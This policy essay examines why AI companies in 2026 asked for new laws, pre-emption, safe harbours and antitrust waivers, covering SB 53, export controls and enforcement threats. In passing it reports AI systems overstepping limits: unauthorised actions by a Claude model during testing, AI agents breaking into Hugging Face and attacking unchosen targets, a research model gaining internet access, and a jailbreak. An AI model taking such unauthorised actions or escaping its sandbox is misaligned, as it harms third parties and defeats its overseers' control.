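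Employees can report problems that their company would prefer not to disclose. SB 53 protects them from retaliation, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The law's protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a problem might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. That law may not help if the danger is legal, which might be true of a near miss that SB 53 doesn't cover.

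Outside testing goes further towards solving Arlen's problem, because it reduces what a company gains by not looking for offences. Suppose independent testers would find half of all offences whatever the company did. In the earlier example, a company that didn't monitor would have five offences and expect to pay $25 million in fines. One that did monitor would have three and expect to pay $15 million. Monitoring would now cut the company's expected fines by $10 million, where before it raised them by $5 million, and the government wouldn't have to offer a discount.

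The UK AI Security Institute provided a small example in August 2026, when it reported unauthorised actions by a Claude model that its staff were testing. Anthropic could not have kept that incident quiet by not searching its records. But outside testers usually need the developer's permission to use an unreleased model, and they see only the tests they run. They would not have found the break-ins in Anthropic's old transcripts unless Anthropic had shared those transcripts with them.

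SB 53 follows what Singer and colleagues call a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and public bodies check their claims. Singer and colleagues note that it has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. If those states copy the publishing requirement without building the means to check what companies publish, developers there will have more documents to produce but little more reason to look for problems.

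## Why AI companies facing enforcement may ask for new laws

A company that fears enforcement can improve its conduct, conceal it, or try to change the law. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) used a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu to describe how companies reduce a law's burden on them. A company can avoid the law, for instance by making a breach harder to detect, or it can lobby for a smaller penalty. Companies often lobby against new rules, but a company facing enforcement may benefit from a new law that removes a larger threat than it creates.

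### How a new law can lower a company's exposure

Suppose each of ten states has a 5% chance of winning $200 million from an AI company, so the company's expected penalty is $100 million. Congress considers a law that would cost the company $30 million to comply with and carry a 40% chance of a $100 million fine. By itself, this law would cost the company an expected $70 million, so the company should oppose it. If the law also pre-empted the states' cases, the company's expected costs would fall by $30 million and it should support the law, even though the federal fine is eight times as likely as a penalty from any one state.

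A safe harbour, which shields a company from liability if it meets stated conditions, can work the same way. A developer might agree to publish a safety plan and pay for outside tests if nobody could then sue it over an accident. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, warned California that this trade is risky while nobody knows how large the risks are or which precautions work. A developer that had met the conditions would also have less reason to look for better precautions.

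An antitrust exemption would reduce only the legal risk of making agreements with rivals. A single regulator can spare a company from conflicting demands and may be easier to influence than fifty attorneys general. But it reduces the company's legal risk much less if the states and private plaintiffs keep their powers.

The same threat can therefore lead a company to support one bill and oppose another. It is hard to infer a company's motives from its support for "regulation" in general without knowing which existing threats the new law would remove.

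### What the companies wanted before the testing incidents

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes and let the state attorney general sue those that didn't. Governor Newsom vetoed it, and a lighter bill, SB 53, succeeded it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compiled their positions on SB 1047 and on federal pre-emption.

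| Company | SB 1047, 2024 | Federal pre-emption of state AI laws, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then gave cautious support | Opposed |
| Google DeepMind | Opposed | Supported |
| Meta | Opposed | Supported |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Supported |
| xAI | Elon Musk supported it | No public position found |

Anthropic supported SB 53 and OpenAI opposed it. Meta called it a step in the right direction after the legislature had passed it.

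OpenAI's requests fit the critics' claim well. In March 2025 it proposed to the White House that companies working voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from the 781 AI bills it counted in state legislatures. That August it asked Newsom to treat developers as meeting California's requirements if they had signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. It later backed the Illinois liability bill, which, according to Wired, would protect developers from claims over catastrophic harm if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI made all these requests before July 2026, so the testing incidents can't explain them.

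Anthropic fits this pattern less well, since it opposed pre-emption and, according to Wired, the Illinois bill. But its 2024 letter on SB 1047 asked California to limit the state's power to act before any harm had occurred, and to rely more on holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes. Anthropic would still have faced lawsuits, but mostly over catastrophes, where the threat of a lawsuit is weaker because the damages could exceed what a company can pay (the judgment-proof problem).

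The companies may have disagreed about pre-emption because they are not equally exposed to state consumer law. It is a bigger threat to OpenAI, Google and Meta because they serve far more ordinary consumers than Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses. Anthropic may have opposed pre-emption on principle, but it also had less to gain from it.

### The export controls of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order asking AI companies to submit new models voluntarily for a 30-day review before release. Ten days later, his administration put export controls on Anthropic's newly released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) traced the decision to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Masnick (2026) recounted that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had told the government about a jailbreak, a way around a model's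 safeguards. Anthropic shut off access to both models.

Two weeks later the administration let Anthropic share Mythos 5 with more than 100 approved companies, but kept Fable 5 blocked without explaining why. It also pressed OpenAI to limit the launch of its Sol model to about 20 government-approved partners. Claims Journal reported that both companies called the government's moves excessive for the safety problems officials had identified.

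Officials were acting on safety worries and did not have to show that either company had broken a safety law, so obeying the law alone could not have protected the companies. Executives responded by asking for rules, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). One called the result "a de facto European-style licensing regime". Paul Lekas, of a trade group that represents leading AI companies, said there was a real need for a formal process. Some companies were afraid to press the White House too hard in case it retaliated with more controls.

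A company may prefer a strict but predictable rule to an unpredictable government. Suppose each month's delay in releasing a model costs $500 million, and there is a 30% chance that officials will block a release for four months. The expected cost is $600 million per release. If a law instead required a one-month review of every model, the cost would be $500 million per release. The company should support that law even though the law guarantees a delay. The company could also plan its launches around the review.

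In July the administration considered creating an independent AI regulator modelled on Finra, the industry-funded body that oversees American brokers. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had published a similar plan for an industry-funded standards body. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all praised it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the administration's version. He later opposed liability exemptions, but the two positions are consistent because a government can create a regulator without taking away anyone's right to sue.

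Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* quoted a source who thought an agreed scale for jailbreak severity might have prevented the controls on Anthropic. Altman was more positive, calling OpenAI's negotiations over the release of GPT-5.6 "a very productive process". He may have been sincere, but a company that feared retaliation would also have had good reason to praise the government.

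The export controls are the clearest case in which fear of government action made AI companies want new rules. But they support only part of the critics' argument. Teachout and others accuse the companies of wanting to escape ordinary law, whereas here the companies feared that officials could act without settled standards.

### What the companies asked for after the incidents

On August 21, 2026, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. It was the first major AI lab to request changes to the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and testing, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It defined serious incidents as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls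 and compromise its confidential information.

This definition closely fits the Hugging Face break-in. Adopting it would have given OpenAI a new duty without removing any existing liability, which counts against the idea that companies support only laws that reduce their exposure. But the duty would have been cheap if SB 53's maximum penalty stayed at $1 million per violation, and OpenAI's rivals would also have had to monitor their models. OpenAI may also have hoped that asking for a stricter law would improve its reputation with the attorneys general who had written to it on August 3.

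Anthropic supported new laws before the incidents. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in January the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the right place to start was a law requiring companies to be open about their safety practices. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that takes a full day to say hello.

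On September 12, Amodei (2026) asked for much more in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for companies to improve their models more slowly. AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown that a group of AI agents could attack targets nobody had chosen for them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

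Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to doing this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Amodei described some of this coordination as "legally challenging" and in need of government support.
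3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

In October, someone leaked an AI bill that Anthropic had drafted. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates were furious because they thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company promised to revise it. A leaked draft is useful evidence because the company has had less chance to adjust it for public opinion. If the advocates read this one correctly, it supports the critics' claim about exposure, though the threat it would have reduced was an order to halt a model. Anthropic had experienced something close to that in June, but no public evidence shows that the export controls influenced the draft, and the bill may have had a flaw that Anthropic had not noticed.

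Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026) outlined a possible federal law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and govern the pace of frontier development more generally. Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) described this approach as a federal floor instead of a ceiling, meaning states could still add stricter rules. If Anthropic holds to that, the proposed law would leave most of the company's exposure under state law unchanged.

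By early December, VandeHei and Allen were describing Anthropic and OpenAI as begging for limits on competition. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted VandeHei and Allen and added that the companies might just want to secure their market position.

### Which exemptions did they seek?

Critics often speak of the AI companies as if they had all asked for the same exemption. Their public requests varied a good deal.

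| Company | What it asked for | Kind of relief |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Federal law in place of state AI laws; limits on liability for catastrophes in Illinois | Pre-emption and a safe harbour |
| Anthropic | A "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety | Antitrust exemption |
| Google | Federal law in place of differing state laws | Pre-emption |
| Meta | Federal law in place of differing state laws | Pre-emption |
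| xAI, now part of SpaceX | No request found in its own name | None found |

Anthropic's waiver was much narrower than the exemption for a joint slowdown that Law360 described. The idea of an exemption predated September. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

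Whether the companies need an exemption depends on what they want to do. Teachout argued that they can share safety information without one. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse and proposed a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) debated whether existing law leaves enough room for genuine safety cooperation or the agencies should publish clearer guidance.

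These arguments are persuasive for sharing information, but less so for a joint slowdown. American courts usually condemn agreements between rivals to limit output without asking whether the rivals had a good reason. The Justice Department can tell companies that it does not intend to challenge a particular plan, but this doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing for triple damages. Companies that sincerely wanted to slow down together would therefore have the same reason to ask for an exemption as companies that wanted to form a cartel.

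The companies' motives would be easier to judge from the details of the exemption than from the request itself. A cartel would gain little from an exemption that covered only safety tests and pauses, with a government observer and an expiry date. One that also covered prices, customers or hiring would be hard to justify on safety grounds.

### The critics' case for existing law

In The Capitol Forum, Teachout offered three explanations for the companies' requests. First, their investors and staff came from an internet industry used to legal immunity. For thirty years, a federal statute, Section 230, had protected websites from many lawsuits over what their users posted. Second, AI companies know much more about forecasting risks than about law. Third, immunity could be worth trillions of dollars to them, and a new regulator would be easier to control than the existing system. The second explanation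 doesn't require bad faith, since engineers might propose a new agency simply because they don't know what courts can already do.

Bessent continued to oppose exemptions after his testimony in September. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that he told the companies, "We cannot absolve you of responsibility". *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley's answer to an antitrust exemption was "Absolutely not". Senator Ted Cruz suggested "how about, don't" to companies that thought they were about to destroy the world.

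Cruz's reply is a good answer to a company that claims it can't control itself, but it is weaker against Amodei's actual argument that commercial competition makes the danger worse. A company that stops alone loses business and may not make the world much safer if its rivals carry on. A company can still slow down a little by itself, as OpenAI and Anthropic later did.

Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, also questioned the companies' sincerity because they wanted stricter safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time. But a company could sincerely want both if it thought rules would take years to pass and an agreement between rivals could start sooner.

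Kessler (2026), in *The Real AI Fear*, a Wall Street Journal column, went further than Teachout and argued that liability makes companies safe much more effectively than regulation does. Kessler gave the example of BMW and Mercedes, which won approval in Germany for self-driving cars that let the driver look away from the road. In 2026 both paused their rollout and returned to systems that a driver must supervise. The companies cited costs, but Kessler was convinced the real reason was that a court would probably blame the carmaker for a crash in the more automated car and the driver for a crash in the supervised one.

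If Kessler is right about the motive, the example shows that liability can affect what companies sell. It doesn't establish which system crashes less, so the carmakers may have moved the blame to drivers without making anyone safer. An AI developer could similarly use contracts to make its business customers responsible for whatever its agents do.

Liability also works poorly for harm that a company could never pay for, as Shavell's model shows. In *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recommended both stronger liability and a new government agency for AI. Teachout also wanted new safety laws, so long as they didn't replace existing ones. Using both liability and regulation seems the most sensible position, since lawsuits compensate victims and can reach conduct that legislators never foresaw, while a regulator can require a precaution before anyone gets hurt.

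The critics also doubted voluntary oversight. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf's newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) replied that those supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator Anthropic invites in can publish a worrying finding, but can't fine the company or stop a release. However, Amodei also called on governments to require other leading developers to match Anthropic's commitment.

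Before the incidents, Yew and Judge had argued that companies can use voluntary tests and evaluations to steer governments away from binding rules and towards standards that the industry controls. In 2024, for instance, Amodei argued against legislating too prescriptively too early, partly because AI testing was immature. By late 2026 he was asking Congress for specific duties. The tests had improved and the models had become more dangerous, so his principles may not have changed, but his request is evidence that Anthropic was no longer using voluntary measures to put off legislation.

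### Comparing the explanations

Fear of existing law is one of several possible reasons for the companies' requests, and the order of events helps in comparing it with the others.

| Date in 2026 | Incident or legal threat | What companies said or did |
|---|---|---|
| June | Export controls on Anthropic; 42-state subpoena to OpenAI | Executives asked for a formal framework |
| July 21–30 | OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins | Anthropic searched its own records |
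| August 3–21 | Letter from 15 attorneys general to OpenAI | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training, then asked for a stronger SB 53 |
| August 24 | Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI | |
| September 12 | | Amodei called for a slower pace |
| September 20 – October 1 | A research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models |
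| Late September | Florida's request for an injunction; California's subpoena | |
| November 12 | Suit by four nonprofits to halt frontier development | |
| November 30 | | Anthropic announced a training delay and proposed a federal law |

Fear of existing law explains the companies' later requests less well than their older ones for pre-emption and safe harbours, which would have cut their exposure directly. If fear were the main reason for the later requests, the most threatened company should have asked for the most, and its requests should have reduced its exposure. OpenAI faced the most investigations, and it reversed its position on SB 53 within three weeks of the letter from the attorneys general, but the amendment it wanted would have added to its duties. Anthropic asked for more than OpenAI did, although no state had announced a subpoena to it.

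A company that sincerely fears accidents should make sacrifices soon after an incident. OpenAI's pauses fit this well. OpenAI announced the first on August 18, four weeks after disclosing the break-in. Axios reported that this pause covered some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The second followed a new incident and lasted 11 days. Both pauses could also have helped OpenAI persuade officials that it was acting responsibly, so they don't rule out a legal motive.

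Anthropic's training delay of at least six weeks is harder to interpret. The company moved the start from November to January to improve its safeguards, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. In the group's response, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) called for companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, and thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. A six-week delay may still hurt a company in a close race, even if it does little to reduce the danger.

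Some of the better evidence of sincerity comes from people who were not speaking for a company. Days before Amodei's September essay, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and said that people building these systems earnestly believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, treated such warnings as marketing, but that seems unlikely to explain why an employee would give up a job. Still, these statements show only what some staff believed, and the executives who decide on lobbying may have other priorities.

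A company that mainly wants to restrict its competitors would probably do a little voluntarily and offer to do much more if everyone else had to as well. Anthropic's speed limit closely fits this pattern. Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026) notes that the company promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, while Amodei proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. OpenAI's proposal for SB 53 would similarly have required its rivals to monitor their models during training.

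A company can want to bind its competitors and also sincerely fear accidents. If it expects to lose its lead by slowing down alone, it has good reason to want a law that slows everyone. Fear of existing law can also lead a company to ask for new laws, because rivals that ignore a risk may cause an accident that leads officials to crack down on the whole industry.

Companies might also want common rules to protect their market position. Amodei promised in his September essay that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which a company in the lead would want. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A company seeking to shut out small competitors would be expected to favour rules with high fixed costs that apply to everyone. But SB 53, which Anthropic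 supported and OpenAI wanted to extend, puts its main duties on the largest developers. A speed limit at the frontier could even help companies that are behind catch up, if it didn't slow them too. Support for new laws has not been confined to market leaders. Musk supported SB 1047 when xAI was a newcomer, and he responded favourably to Amodei's plan in 2026.

Investors could make a company more or less likely to ask for new laws. Before a share sale, a company might call for settled rules to reassure buyers who fear sudden government action. It might also describe its risks in public because investors find it harder to sue over a danger they knew about. But frightening people about a product may discourage them from buying shares, and investors don't usually like delays. Karpf noted that Amodei's concerns had not led Anthropic to put off its own share sale.

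Anthropic's shares were already trading by November 30 and had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before. Parekh reported that they rose about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading after Amodei announced the delay and the proposed law. Investors evidently didn't regard the plan as a disaster, but one morning's price is weak evidence of Anthropic's reasons for it. The announcement would also have been a risky way to raise the price, since nobody could be sure how investors would react to a six-week delay.

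No single explanation accounts for all the requests. Legal exposure explains the demands for pre-emption and safe harbours fairly well, and the export controls explain much of the demand for predictable federal rules. The incidents better explain OpenAI's pauses and its change of mind about SB 53. Competition probably explains why the companies offered to do more under a law that applied to all of them than they would do alone.

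Companies' reactions to a bill in the next Congress, which Democrats will control from January 2027, could distinguish these motives better than the events of 2026 have. The bill would need to impose strict duties on every frontier developer but leave state law, private lawsuits and antitrust law unchanged. A company that feared accidents or wanted to bind its rivals could still support it, but one that mainly wanted relief from existing law would gain nothing and should oppose it.
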